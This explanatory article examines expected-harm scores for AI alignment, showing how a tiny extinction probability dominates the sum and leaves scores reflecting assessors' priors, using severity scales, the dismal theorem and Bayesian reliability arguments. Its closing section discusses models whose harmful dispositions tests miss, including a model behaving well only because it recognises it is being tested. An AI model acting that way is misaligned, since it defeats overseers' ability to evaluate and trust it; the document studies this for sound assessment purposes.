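# How a small probability of extinction makes expected-harm alignment scores reflect the assessor's prior

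## Scoring an AI system's alignment by expected harm

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system act according to human intentions or values. An expected-harm score is one way to measure how well a system does this. An assessor, such as a laboratory, regulator or outside tester, lists the harms the system might cause, multiplies each harm's probability by its severity, and adds the results. A lower total means a better-aligned system.

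When the list of harms includes human extinction, even a very small probability of it can outweigh every other harm in the sum. Nobody can measure that probability by watching the system at work, so two careful assessors may give the same system very different scores because they held different opinions about extinction before they examined the system.

### Grades and verdicts

According to *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (2024), most earlier researchers treated misalignment as a global characteristic of an AI system, and often as a binary one. A binary verdict is awkward to apply because every system in wide use sometimes does something that its users or developers did not want. A strict standard would therefore classify all of them as misaligned, and a looser one would need a cutoff on some scale of misalignment.

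Definitions of alignment often treat it as a matter of degree. Under one of the rival conceptions in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), a system is misaligned "insofar as" its outputs fall short of what people want. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) treats alignment as a continuous property of the range of outcomes that a system's decisions might cause, which an assessor estimates by simulating many of those outcomes at random.

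Grades are also used in training. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI calculated the reward by multiplying a safety grade by a helpfulness grade, each from 0 to 1. This replaced a reward for correctly refusing or complying. An answer with a severe violation gets no reward, however helpful it is, while a borderline violation removes only part of the reward.

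A grade for conduct alone still leaves out how much damage the conduct does. In Anthropic's April 2026 safety document, its model Claude Mythos Preview had the best score for misaligned behaviour in the comparison, about 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, according to the notes in *Automated Behavioral Audit*. Yet *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* quotes the same document as putting overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". Both can be true, because a more capable model may misbehave less often but do more damage when it does. To reflect both, a grade has to combine frequency with severity.

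### The terms of the sum

A probability measures how likely an event is, from 0 to 1. An assessor can estimate the probability of a recurring event, such as a wrong answer to a medical question, by counting how often it happens, but the probability of an event that has never happened is a degree of belief. A severity weight, S, measures how bad an outcome is in a stated unit, such as deaths. The expected value of an uncertain quantity is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities.

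Take an invented medical assistant that answers a million questions a year. If one answer in 500,000 leads to a death, the expected toll is 2 deaths a year. If one answer in 10,000 leads to an injury, and the assessor counts an injury as a hundredth of a death, the 100 expected injuries add 1 more. The total for these ordinary harms is 3 deaths a year. They are frequent enough for someone to count or sample them, and their total is the bulk term, B. If the list also includes extinction, with probability p over the same year, the full score is

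Score = B + pS

where S is now the severity of extinction, about eight billion deaths if the assessor counts only people alive today. The product pS is the tail term, and p is the tail probability. The name comes from statistics, where the tail of a distribution is the region of rare, extreme values.

Such a score is appealing partly because its unit is easy to understand. Someone who knows nothing about the tests behind a score of three deaths a year can still compare it with the number of deaths from a drug's side effects or on a stretch of road. A common unit also lets an assessor add a frequent small harm to a rare large one, which isn't possible with a plain count of failures.

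Engineers have also long used this method. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, trace its rise to the Apollo space programme and describe its use in nuclear power, where engineers identify the sequences of events that could damage a reactor core and estimate the probability of each. Most tests of AI systems measure much less. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and found that 79 percent relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. Yu and colleagues recommend treating risk as severity times likelihood.

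Assessors can estimate much of the bulk term from data. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model, failed to refuse 17.4 percent of test requests for sexual content and a similar 15.3 percent of those involving violence or extremism. Yu and colleagues multiplied each failure rate by how often real users make such requests, which is 5.93 percent of the time for sexual content and 0.79 percent for violence or extremism. They estimated that, among all user requests, about 1 in 100 leads to a failure involving sexual content and about 1 in 800 to one involving violence or extremism. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the usage log behind these figures is an imperfect sample, but a better log would improve the estimate.

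Two more terms describe what evidence does to a probability. The prior is the probability an assessor holds before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability after taking it into account. Suppose a model may have a defect that would show up on one test prompt in twenty, and an assessor's prior for the defect is 10 percent. Sixty prompts then turn up nothing. A defective model would pass all sixty only about 4.6 percent of the time, while a sound model would always pass. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines these figures:

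(0.10 × 0.046) / (0.10 × 0.046 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.005

The posterior is 0.5 percent. A more suspicious assessor who started at 50 percent would end at about 4 percent. Sixty prompts shrank the gap between the two assessors from 40 percentage points to less than 4, because testing would probably have exposed a defect of this kind.

### How published scores are built

The scores now in print combine severity with something like likelihood, though few of them use a true probability. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, put 2,400 hazardous scientific questions to 31 AI systems and scored each answer by the formula

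Harm = H × R × (E + N) / 8

H is the hazard level of the question, from 1 to 5. It depends on how strictly regulations control the subject and how clearly the question shows harmful intent. R is 0 if the system refuses and 1 if it answers. E, for executability, runs from 1 to 4 and measures how close the answer comes to a complete, workable plan. N, for net-new risk, also runs from 1 to 4 and measures how much the answer adds to what is already in public sources.

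For example, a system answers a question at hazard level 4, so R is 1. The answer sets out most of the procedure with only minor gaps, so E is 3, but the material is easy to find online, so N is 2. The score is 4 × 1 × (3 + 2) / 8, or 2.5. A refusal would have scored 0, and the worst possible answer to the worst possible question would score 5.

Averaged over all the questions, the score behaves like an expected value. OpenAI's o3 answered only 17.8 percent of the questions, with a mean harm of 3.372 per answer, while its GPT-5.4 answered 81.2 percent, with a mean of 1.783. Multiplying the two figures for each model gives about 0.60 for o3 and 1.45 for GPT-5.4, close to the overall means of 0.597 and 1.440 that Li and colleagues report. So o3 scores much better overall, although its answers were nearly twice as harmful on average. Whether that ranking holds in real use depends on whether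 users ask the same mix of questions.

Li and colleagues also measured how well human assessors agree. Three doctoral candidates with matching expertise rated each of 173 answers. When they gave a single overall grade for harm, their agreement was 0.568, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. With the formula, it rose to 0.832. Some of that gain probably comes from the formula using the same hazard level for all three raters, but they also agreed much more on executability (0.811) and net-new risk (0.768) than on the overall grade. Assessors who have a text to read and a clear rubric can resolve most of their disagreements.

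Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, come closer to the textbook definition. Their metric is

Expected harm = severity × Pr(execution | model response)

The second factor is the probability that a user succeeds in carrying out the harmful act, given the model's response. Chen and colleagues infer this probability from the act's legality and the expertise, equipment and time it would take, not from counts of completed acts. They treat harder acts as less likely to succeed, and rate severity from 1 to 5. *Safe for Whom?* (2025), an evaluation of advice to vulnerable users, also rates likelihood and severity separately, using a scale of 1 to 7 for each.

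None of these scales has a natural unit. Yu and colleagues object that it is often unclear whether each step up a severity scale means the same increase in harm. They propose multiplying a benchmark failure rate by real-world prevalence and by severity, with the result in money or any other unit. They illustrate this by estimating the yearly cost of copyright claims against a medium-sized chatbot service, rounding each figure to its order of magnitude. One factor in the estimate concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

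| Factor | Rounded value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on copyright tests under jailbreak | 1 in 100 | 0.6 percent for GPT-4 Turbo |
| Share of real requests that use a jailbreak | 1 in 100 | 9,845 of 1,039,785 requests |
| Share of complaints that reach court | 1 in 1,000 | 3,944 lawsuits against about 2 million takedown notices a year |
| Requests per year | 3 million | 1,000 daily users with 10 requests each |
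| Typical award | $30,000 | Midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, of 202 US awards |

The product is about $10,000 a year. Yu and colleagues offer it as an illustration of the method, and they used the typical award to exclude rare, ruinous ones. A strict expected value would average over all awards. If the logarithms of the awards follow a bell curve with the spread that Yu and colleagues give, the average award is about $400,000, roughly thirteen times the typical one. Rare large awards therefore account for most of the expected loss, even in a calculation about copyright.

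### When a score claims to cover every harm

The scores of Li, Chen, Yu and their colleagues measure harmful outputs or the resulting losses, and include no term for extinction. Chen and colleagues label the top of their severity scale "catastrophic harm", but that level counts as a 5, only five times as much as the lowest. On such a scale, a one-in-a-million chance of the worst outcome adds 0.000005 to the score. The cap prevents unlikely catastrophes from dominating the score, but it also makes one catastrophe equivalent to five minor incidents. That may be a reasonable trade-off for comparing models' answers to dangerous questions.

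It is much less reasonable when a score is meant to cover all the harm a system might do. The framework of Wisakanto and colleagues has a similarly broad scope. Assessors estimate the likelihood and severity of risks across a system's capabilities and uses, and a report card aggregates the results. The six severity levels run from "marginal but non-trivial" to "globally catastrophic", and the examples at the top include an AI system that disempowers humanity. Wisakanto and colleagues set the upper end of each level by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (21, 34, 55 and so on), so the top of level 6 is about 5.6 billion times the top of level 1. They ask assessors for broad bands of likelihood instead of exact probabilities because historical data on such events is scarce or absent. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also models misalignment risk as expected harm, though only for catastrophic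 outcomes.

Against a score with this scope, the argument runs as follows.

1. **The tail term dominates the sum.** If the unit is deaths, S is about eight billion, and pS exceeds B unless p is extraordinarily small.
2. **Observed behaviour hardly constrains the tail probability.** A system that would never cause a catastrophe and a system that would cause one in some rare situation can produce identical test records. If testing could pin p down, a dominant tail term would be no defect, since the score would be reporting the most important fact about the system.
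3. **Assessors' estimates of the tail probability differ widely.** Their priors start far apart, and the evidence does little to bring their posteriors together. If assessors happened to agree on p, their scores would agree too, whether or not the shared figure was correct.
4. **So differences in score mostly report differences between assessors.** When two assessors publish different totals, even for two different systems, a reader cannot tell from the totals whether the systems differ or only the priors.

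## When one rare outcome outweighs everything else in the sum

Round numbers are enough to test whether the tail term dominates the sum. In this invented example, assistant X causes ordinary harm equivalent to 40 deaths a year, and assistant Y causes harm equivalent to 400. Extinction counts as eight billion deaths. We assume for now that the assessor gives both assistants the same tail probability, and we try three values for it.

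| Tail probability per year | Tail term | Score of X | Score of Y | Tail share, X | Tail share, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 8 | 48 | 408 | 16.7% | 2.0% |
| One in a million | 8,000 | 8,040 | 8,400 | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| One in a thousand | 8,000,000 | 8,000,040 | 8,000,400 | 99.9995% | 99.995% |

Each assistant behaves the same way in every row, but the relative gap between their scores shrinks as the tail probability rises. At one in a billion, the scores still reflect the difference between the assistants, with Y's score 8.5 times X's, not far below the tenfold difference in their ordinary harm. At one in a million, Y's score is only 4.5 percent higher than X's, and at one in a thousand the two scores agree to four significant figures.

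### Where the tail takes over

The tail term equals the bulk term when pS = B, so the break-even probability is B/S. For X that is 40 divided by eight billion, or 5 in a billion. For Y it is 50 in a billion. The tail share depends only on how p compares with this figure. Dividing the top and bottom of pS/(B + pS) by S gives

Tail share = p / (p + B/S)

At the break-even probability, the tail contributes half the score. At ten times that probability it contributes 91 percent, and at a hundred times, 99 percent. If the probability of extinction is one in a million per year, an assistant would have to cause 8,000 deaths a year for the bulk term to equal the tail term. At one in a thousand, it would have to cause eight million, more than a tenth of all deaths in the world. So the tail outweighs everything else for any ordinary product, unless the assessor puts the yearly chance of extinction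 in the billionths.

This problem gets worse as a system's ordinary harm falls, because the tail then makes up more of its score. Y has the lower tail share in every row only because it does more ordinary harm. If X's developer cut X's ordinary harm from 40 deaths to 4, the break-even probability would fall to 0.5 in a billion.

The tail share also measures how sensitive the score is to the assessor's opinion. Raising p by 1 percent raises the tail term by 1 percent, which adds 0.01 × pS to the score. As a fraction of the whole score, that is

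0.01 × pS / (B + pS) = 1% × tail share

When p is one in a million, a 1 percent change in p therefore moves X's score by 0.995 percent, while a 1 percent change in X's ordinary harm moves it by 0.005 percent. If the assessor doubles p, the score rises from 8,040 to 16,040, but if the developer halves the ordinary harm, the score falls only to 8,020, a change that rounding would hide.

### The level of a score and the order of two scores

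All of this concerns the level of the score. The order of the two assistants is another matter. Subtract X's score from Y's and the tail terms cancel:

(400 + pS) − (40 + pS) = 360

Y comes out worse by 360 deaths at every value of p, so two assessors who disagree a thousandfold about the probability of extinction will still rank the assistants the same way. That ranking reflects the assistants' behaviour, but only their ordinary harm, because adding the same number to both scores doesn't show which assistant is more likely to lead to catastrophe. An assessor who always uses the same p for both assistants could leave out the extinction term, and only the totals would change.

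The cancellation fails when the assessor gives each model its own tail probability. X then has the worse score whenever its tail probability exceeds Y's by more than 360 divided by eight billion, or 4.5 in 100 million. The relative difference this requires shrinks as the probabilities rise. If Y's is one in a billion, X's must be more than 46 times as high, and an assessor might need a real reason to assign such different values. If Y's is one in a million, X's must be more than 4.5 percent higher, and if Y's is one in a thousand, more than 0.0045 percent higher. Nobody can estimate the chance of extinction to within a few percent, and forecasters differ about it by far more than that.

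It makes sense to give models different tail probabilities, because a more capable system can do more damage when it misbehaves. A shared p is easiest to defend for systems of similar ability in similar uses, such as two products built on the same underlying model. It is harder to defend when comparing an old model with a much stronger successor, where the tail may well determine their ranking.

Absolute scores have no such protection. Suppose a regulator licenses any assistant that scores below 1,000 deaths a year. X passes if its tail probability is below 120 in a billion, and Y passes if its tail probability is below 75 in a billion. An assessor who assigns both assistants the same tail probability will pass both if it is below 75 in a billion and fail both if it is above 120 in a billion. The tenfold difference in ordinary harm affects the result only in the narrow range between those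 figures. The argument about priors is thus much stronger against a score that has to be meaningful by itself, such as one compared with a licensing threshold, than against a ranking made with a shared p.

### How the severity scale sets the weight of catastrophe

So far S has been a count of deaths. Many assessors instead use a scale with a few levels, and this choice can matter as much as the choice of p. A large expert survey from 2026 shows how much.

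Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a Delphi study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of the others. The MIT-led team asked 272 experts on AI risk about 24 kinds of risk, with each expert rating only the kinds they knew. The experts considered how much harm each risk might cause in the next five years if organisations and governments took no new precautions, and spread 100 percentage points over five levels, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Level 5 means, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy.

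The expected severity of a risk is the average level, weighted by those points. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an online chart of the results, gives an example in which an expert assigns 20 percent to level 1, 30 percent each to levels 2 and 3, 15 percent to level 4 and 5 percent to level 5. The average is 2.55. Level 5, the catastrophic level, contributes 0.05 × 5, or 0.25, about a tenth of the total.

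We can keep the expert's probabilities unchanged and measure the harm in deaths. The study's scale for physical harm has no deaths at levels 1 and 2, up to 99 casualties at level 3 and up to a million at level 4. If we take 10 deaths as typical of level 3, 10,000 as typical of level 4, and one million, the minimum, for level 5, the expected toll is 3 + 1,500 + 50,000, or 51,503 deaths. The catastrophic level now contributes 97 percent of the total.

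The same switch separates risks that tie on the five-level scale. In the study, "dangerous capabilities" means AI systems able to cause mass harm, for instance through weapons development or deception, and "competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems. Both have an expected severity of 3.49, but the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophe and competitive dynamics 16.6 percent. The averages match because the experts placed the rest of their probability slightly higher on the scale for competitive dynamics, at a mean level of about 3.2, compared with 3.1 for dangerous capabilities.

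If each catastrophic (level 5) outcome is counted as a million deaths, those outcomes alone contribute 215,000 expected deaths for dangerous capabilities and 166,000 for competitive dynamics. Levels 1 to 4 can add at most about 8,000 to either figure, however the experts distributed their points. The two risks are therefore no longer tied, and dangerous capabilities scores at least 23 percent worse. If every level 5 outcome meant extinction, the gap between them would be 392 million expected deaths.

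This calculation isolates the effect of the scale. It doesn't forecast deaths, because an expert could also choose level 5 when considering financial losses or damage to democracy. The answers also don't firmly establish which risk is more likely to end in catastrophe, because the 95 percent confidence intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9 to 26.4 percent) and competitive dynamics (12.0 to 21.6 percent) overlap.

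Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that much depends on how the levels are defined. After a pilot test, they raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, partly because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year. They also suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, which their scale places at the same level as a million deaths, might belong closer to a hundred million. That change would make the outcome equivalent to a hundred times as many deaths, but it would still score 5 on the five-level scale.

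The definition of catastrophe affects the tail probability p as well as the severity weight S, since fewer outcomes meet a stricter definition. Two assessors with identical views of the future can therefore publish different values for both, and a reader has to know both assessors' definitions before comparing either value.

### Caps and future generations

An assessor who finds the tail term too powerful can cap severity. If no outcome counts for more than a million deaths, X's break-even probability rises from 5 in a billion to 4 in 100,000. With a tail probability of one in a million, X now scores 41 and Y scores 401, and even with one in a thousand the scores are 1,040 and 1,400. The scores again reflect differences between the assistants over most of the range in which assessors might disagree.

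The drawback of this cap is that deaths beyond the first million don't count. A system with a two-in-a-million chance of killing a million people therefore ranks as worse than one with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. Some people may accept that for a limited purpose, as with the severity scale of Chen and colleagues. But the cap is a judgement about how to value very large numbers of lives, and no test of an AI system could show that a million is the right cap.

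Counting future generations has the opposite effect. About 130 million people are born each year. If humanity would otherwise last another thousand years at that rate, extinction also prevents 130 billion lives. An assessor who counts each of them as a death gets an S of 138 billion, about 17 times as high as before. Over a million years, S rises to about 130 trillion, and X's break-even probability drops to about 3 in ten trillion. Even the cautious estimate of one in a billion would then give X a score of about 130,000, nearly all of it from the tail.

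A discount rate, which gives less weight to harms further in the future, reduces these numbers. At 1 percent a year, all future births count as 13 billion lives, and S is only 21 billion. At 0.1 percent, they count as 130 billion. Other assessors would leave out future people because they think extinction does not harm someone who never comes to exist. Philosophers have long disagreed about this. A score with an extinction term therefore depends on the assessor's values as well as the prior, and two assessors who agree on every probability can publish scores that differ by a factor of thousands because they disagree about whether to count future people.

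The sum may not even converge, because nobody knows how long humanity would last without a catastrophe. Suppose an assessor thinks the chance of lasting at least N more years is inversely proportional to N, so that ten million years is a tenth as likely as one million. Each tenfold increase in N then adds the same amount to the expected number of future lives, and the total grows without limit unless the assessor applies a discount rate or caps N.

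### The dismal theorem

The best-known result about sums of this kind is the dismal theorem, which comes from the economics of climate change. Weitzman (2009) introduced it in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* to show what happens to a cost-benefit analysis when nobody can put a firm limit on the damage.

The model tracks consumption, the goods and services people have left after damage from warming, now and about two centuries from now. The theorem assumes that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people the less they have, and that its value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. In the main case, an extra unit is worth C to the power −η, where C is consumption as a fraction of today's level and η (eta) measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth a hundred times as much to people who have lost nine-tenths of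 their consumption. The theorem also assumes that consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

The remaining assumption is that nobody knows how widely future consumption might vary, so people have to estimate the spread from a finite number of observations, n. They begin with a prior that makes large spreads unlikely but rules none out. The prior gives a spread s a weight proportional to s to the power −k, where k is the prior's strength.

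If the logarithm of consumption followed a bell curve and people knew its spread, the expected value would be finite, because as falls got larger, their probability would shrink faster than the value of a lost unit grew. But if people have to estimate the spread, there is some chance that the true curve is much wider than it looks. Averaging over all the possible curves produces a "fat" tail, in which the probability of an extreme fall declines much more slowly.

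Let z be the size of the fall, measured as the drop in the logarithm of consumption. Far out in the tail, the probability is proportional to 1 divided by z to the power n + k. The value of an extra unit at that point is e to the power ηz. What each possible fall contributes to the expected value is therefore proportional to

e^(ηz) / z^(n+k)

If η = 2 and n + k = 10, the expression is about 0.002 when z is 5, about 0.05 when z is 10, and about 23,000 when z is 20. It falls until z = (n + k)/η and then grows without bound, because an exponential eventually outgrows any power. More observations move the turning point to a larger z, but no finite number prevents the eventual growth. The expected value of an extra unit of future consumption, which Weitzman uses as an index of what uncertainty about the future costs people today, is therefore infinite.

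To get a usable answer, Weitzman stops consumption from falling below some minimum, which he derives from the rate at which people trade consumption for safety. For an individual, studies put the value of a statistical life (the sum people would pay to avoid a small risk of death, divided by the size of that risk) at very roughly a hundred times yearly consumption. The multiple for civilisation as a whole is presumably larger, but nobody knows by how much. With a multiple of 1,000, Weitzman calculates that society should give up about 83 percent of its consumption to remove a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. His formulas give 33 percent for a multiple of 100 and 98 percent for a multiple of 10,000. The answer therefore depends heavily on a multiple that he expects to know only to within a factor of ten at best.

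Enough data would eventually bring the calculation close to the truth for any fixed minimum, but however much data there is, someone can change the result by lowering the minimum. A different prior doesn't help much either. If it gives very large spreads a low enough probability, the answer is finite but depends on how low that probability is. Weitzman also objects to rounding small, imprecise probabilities down to zero, which he calls arbitrary.

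Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which leave out a wide range of uncertain situations. In a later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) develops the case, objecting first to Weitzman's assumption that near-zero consumption is infinitely bad. Under that assumption, the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of a strike were 1 in 10 to the power of a million, and no society behaves like that. Treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad, instead of infinitely bad, removes the result.

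A limit on the uncertain quantity itself has the same effect. In the climate case, that quantity is the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. Nordhaus estimates a ceiling of about 12°C from 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core records. Carbon dioxide and temperature rise together in those records, but warming also releases carbon dioxide, so comparing the two overstates the effect of the gas and can provide an upper limit. He also examined ten-year falls in output per head in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Severe falls were common, but extreme ones were too rare for the theorem to apply unless people are much more averse to risk than economists usually find. This evidence is weaker for extinction, because no country in the sample lost everything.

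Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already conceded that the infinity is easy to remove. But he thought this left a very large number whose size depends on obscure details of how the analyst thinned or cut off the tail. A ceiling on temperature would not determine that size, because the damage at very high temperatures is almost unknown.

For an expected-harm score, Nordhaus has the stronger argument about infinity. A score that counts only people alive today cannot exceed eight billion deaths. It can show what Nordhaus calls "weak tail dominance", where unlikely outcomes have a large effect but the total converges as the analyst includes more of them. "Strong tail dominance", where the total never converges, requires an unlimited S, such as an undiscounted count of future generations. But Weitzman's point about the cut-off still holds in full. With a tail probability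 of one in a million, X scores 41 if severity is capped at a million deaths, 8,040 if it is capped at the present population, and about 130 million if the assessor counts a million years of descendants.

Nordhaus also objects that the theorem contains no policies. An uncertainty that affects two policies equally cancels out when people compare them, just as the tail term does when X and Y have the same p. If nothing could stop the very worst asteroids, for example, the chance of one arriving would be no reason to prefer any policy over another. A choice between AI systems is different if one is more likely than the other to cause a catastrophe, because the difference in probability does not cancel out. For X and Y, a difference of 4.5 in 100 million is enough to decide the choice.

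## What observed behaviour can show about very rare catastrophes

The argument's second premise is that observed behaviour hardly constrains the tail probability. Most testing counts a system's failures as it works, and for extinction the count is always zero. A count of zero still gives some information, and we can work out how much with a simple rule.

### Counting clean episodes

Suppose a system has the same probability f of taking a catastrophic action in every episode, where an episode is one complete task or conversation, and suppose the episodes are independent of each other. The probability of n clean episodes in a row is then (1 − f)^n. To find the largest f that a clean record leaves plausible, we set this probability equal to 5 percent:

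(1 − f)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − f) ≈ −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is almost exactly −f, so

f ≈ 3/n

The rule of three gives 3/n as a 95 percent upper bound on f after n clean episodes, because a higher f would produce such a run less than 5 percent of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet met a particular complication. After 300 operations without one, a surgeon can rule out only a risk above 1 percent.

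A million clean episodes bring the bound down to 3 in a million, which still allows 3,000 catastrophic actions over a billion episodes. For extinction, the bound has to be far lower. Assistant X in the previous section had a break-even probability of 5 in a billion per year. If X handles a billion episodes a year, and any of them could end in extinction, the probability per episode has to be below 5 in a billion billion. By the rule of three, showing that would take 600 million years of clean traffic.

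The rule also assumes that the test episodes are a fair sample of real use. A million episodes that testers generate from a few hundred templates contain much less information than a million independent ones.

The bound is not an estimate of the probability either, and using it as one out of caution can distort an expected-harm score. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a paper on events that have not yet occurred in the data, warns that upper bounds of this kind can backfire when people use them in further calculations. If every catastrophic action meant extinction, a bound of 3 in a million would add 24,000 expected deaths per episode to the score. Doubling the number of tests without a catastrophe would halve that figure for any system, so the score would mostly reflect how many tests were run.

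### Two assessors with the same clean record

When assessors apply Bayes' rule to an unknown proportion, they usually use a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), as the prior. Its mean is a/(a + b), and it is convenient because observing n clean episodes changes it to Beta(a, b + n). When a is 1, b therefore works like a number of clean episodes that the assessor has counted in the system's favour before observing any.

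Take a pessimist whose prior is Beta(1, 999) and an optimist whose prior is Beta(1, 999,999,999). Both then see the same clean tests.

| Mean probability of a catastrophic action per episode | Pessimist | Optimist | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1,000,000 |
| After a million clean episodes | 1 in 1,001,000 | 1 in 1.001 billion | 1,000 |
| After a billion clean episodes | 1 in 1.000001 billion | 1 in 2 billion | 2 |

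A million clean episodes cut the pessimist's estimate a thousandfold but lowered the optimist's by only a tenth of a percent. The pessimist still expects about 1,000 catastrophic actions in the next billion episodes, and the optimist expects one. The pessimist's estimate now depends almost entirely on the number of tests, while the optimist's still depends almost entirely on her prior.

Testing settles disagreements about more frequent failures. If the two assessors had started with estimates of 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, the same million episodes would have brought their estimates to within 0.1 percent of each other. A clean record of n episodes fails to bring the estimates together only when one assessor starts well below 1/n, and anyone who thinks extinction very unlikely starts far below that.

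A noninformative prior does not solve the problem, because there are several to choose from and they give different estimates. After a million clean episodes, Beta(1, 1), which treats all proportions as equally likely, gives a mean of about 1 in a million. Beta(0.5, 0.5), also a standard choice, gives half that, and a Beta(a, b) prior with a and b both close to zero gives a mean close to zero. These differences would hardly matter if the data contained plenty of failures, but *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that such priors can lead to conflicting conclusions when there are none. The paper recommends that analysts build what they know into the prior and use the whole posterior. That is more honest, but it makes the result depend heavily on the assessor's opinion again.

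### Failure-free hours in aircraft software

Engineers faced this difficulty long before anyone tested language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined what anyone can establish about software that must almost never fail. Their main example was the requirement that critical systems in civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. This limit is less extreme than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

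In their model, failures occur at a constant but unknown rate of λ (lambda) per hour, so the probability of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt). The observer begins with a flat prior, which gives every rate the same weight. After t₀ hours without a failure, the posterior density for λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the probability of survival over this posterior gives

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

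When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. For an even chance of another billion hours, the observer would need to have already watched a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that a flat prior is rather unrealistic, so they also worked backwards. They took a system that must have an even chance of lasting a million hours but is tested for only a thousand, and looked for priors that would let an observer conclude, after a clean test, that it met the requirement. Under two such priors, the observer already gave the system a 45.8 percent and a 49.9 percent chance of lasting a million hours before the test began. The test added only about four percentage points in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so nearly all the confidence came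 from the prior. Conservative Bayesian methods, which require only part of a prior, reduce this reliance on the prior but don't remove it.

An assessor could look for further support in a developer's earlier products. If a method has succeeded all n times it was used, and the assessor began with no opinion about its success rate, the probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten leave a 1 in 12 chance of failure. Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, built a fuller model in which each product in a family has its own reliability, and found that even a perfect family record raises confidence in a new product only modestly. Their model assumes that the observer has no reason to expect one product to be more reliable than another, which is hard to accept for a new AI model that can do dangerous things its predecessors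 could not.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject twenty years later and found their basic message still valid. Some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for the Sizewell B reactor two decades earlier. They also explained that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available, and is not fixed at a figure such as 1 in 10,000, as some readers had thought they meant.

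Faster computers made very long simulated tests practical, but this shifted the doubt to the test harness, the software that runs the tests, and to the oracle, the procedure that decides whether each result is correct. AI testing has the same weakness. A developer can simulate a million episodes, but they provide little evidence if the simulations don't resemble real use or if the oracle cannot detect a catastrophic action.

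### Dispositions that tests may miss

So far we have assumed that every episode is a new chance to see a failure. Now suppose a model would cause serious harm only if it had a real opportunity, such as control of an actual power grid. Testers can simulate a grid but can't give the model control of a real one, so the tests may never create the conditions in which it would cause harm.

Let q be the prior probability that the system has this disposition, and d the probability that testing would reveal it if it were there. A system with the disposition passes with probability 1 − d, and a system without it always passes. The total probability of a clean result is q(1 − d) + (1 − q), or 1 − qd, and Bayes' rule gives

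Posterior = q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

With q at 1 percent, the posterior is about 0.5 percent if d is 0.5 and about 0.1 percent if d is 0.9. If d is zero, the posterior stays at 1 percent no matter how many tests the system passed.

More tests help only if they raise d. In the opening section's example, a defect showed up on one prompt in twenty, so sixty prompts gave a d of about 0.95, and more prompts would have pushed it closer to 1. Repetition does not help in the same way when all the tests share a blind spot. If a model behaves differently whenever the grid is real, even a million tests on simulated grids will not reveal the problem.

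A clean record can even create disagreement. Two assessors might both start with q at 1 percent, but one trusts the tests (d = 0.99) and the other does not (d = 0.1). After the same clean result, the trusting assessor's probability is about 0.01 percent and the sceptic's is about 0.9 percent, which is about ninety times higher.

Assessors who disagree about d cannot easily settle the matter by counting. They would need a collection of systems known to have the disposition, so that they could count how many the tests caught. Nobody has such a collection for catastrophic dispositions. Developers can deliberately train a flaw into a model and ask testers to find it, but the resulting detection rate applies to accidental flaws only if those are equally easy to find.

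Judging d is even harder if the model can tell a test from real use. It may behave well in the test because it would also behave well in real use, or only because it recognises the test, and the transcript may look the same either way. More realistic tests should raise d, but the assessor then has to judge how realistic they seem to the model, which may notice cues that the testers missed.

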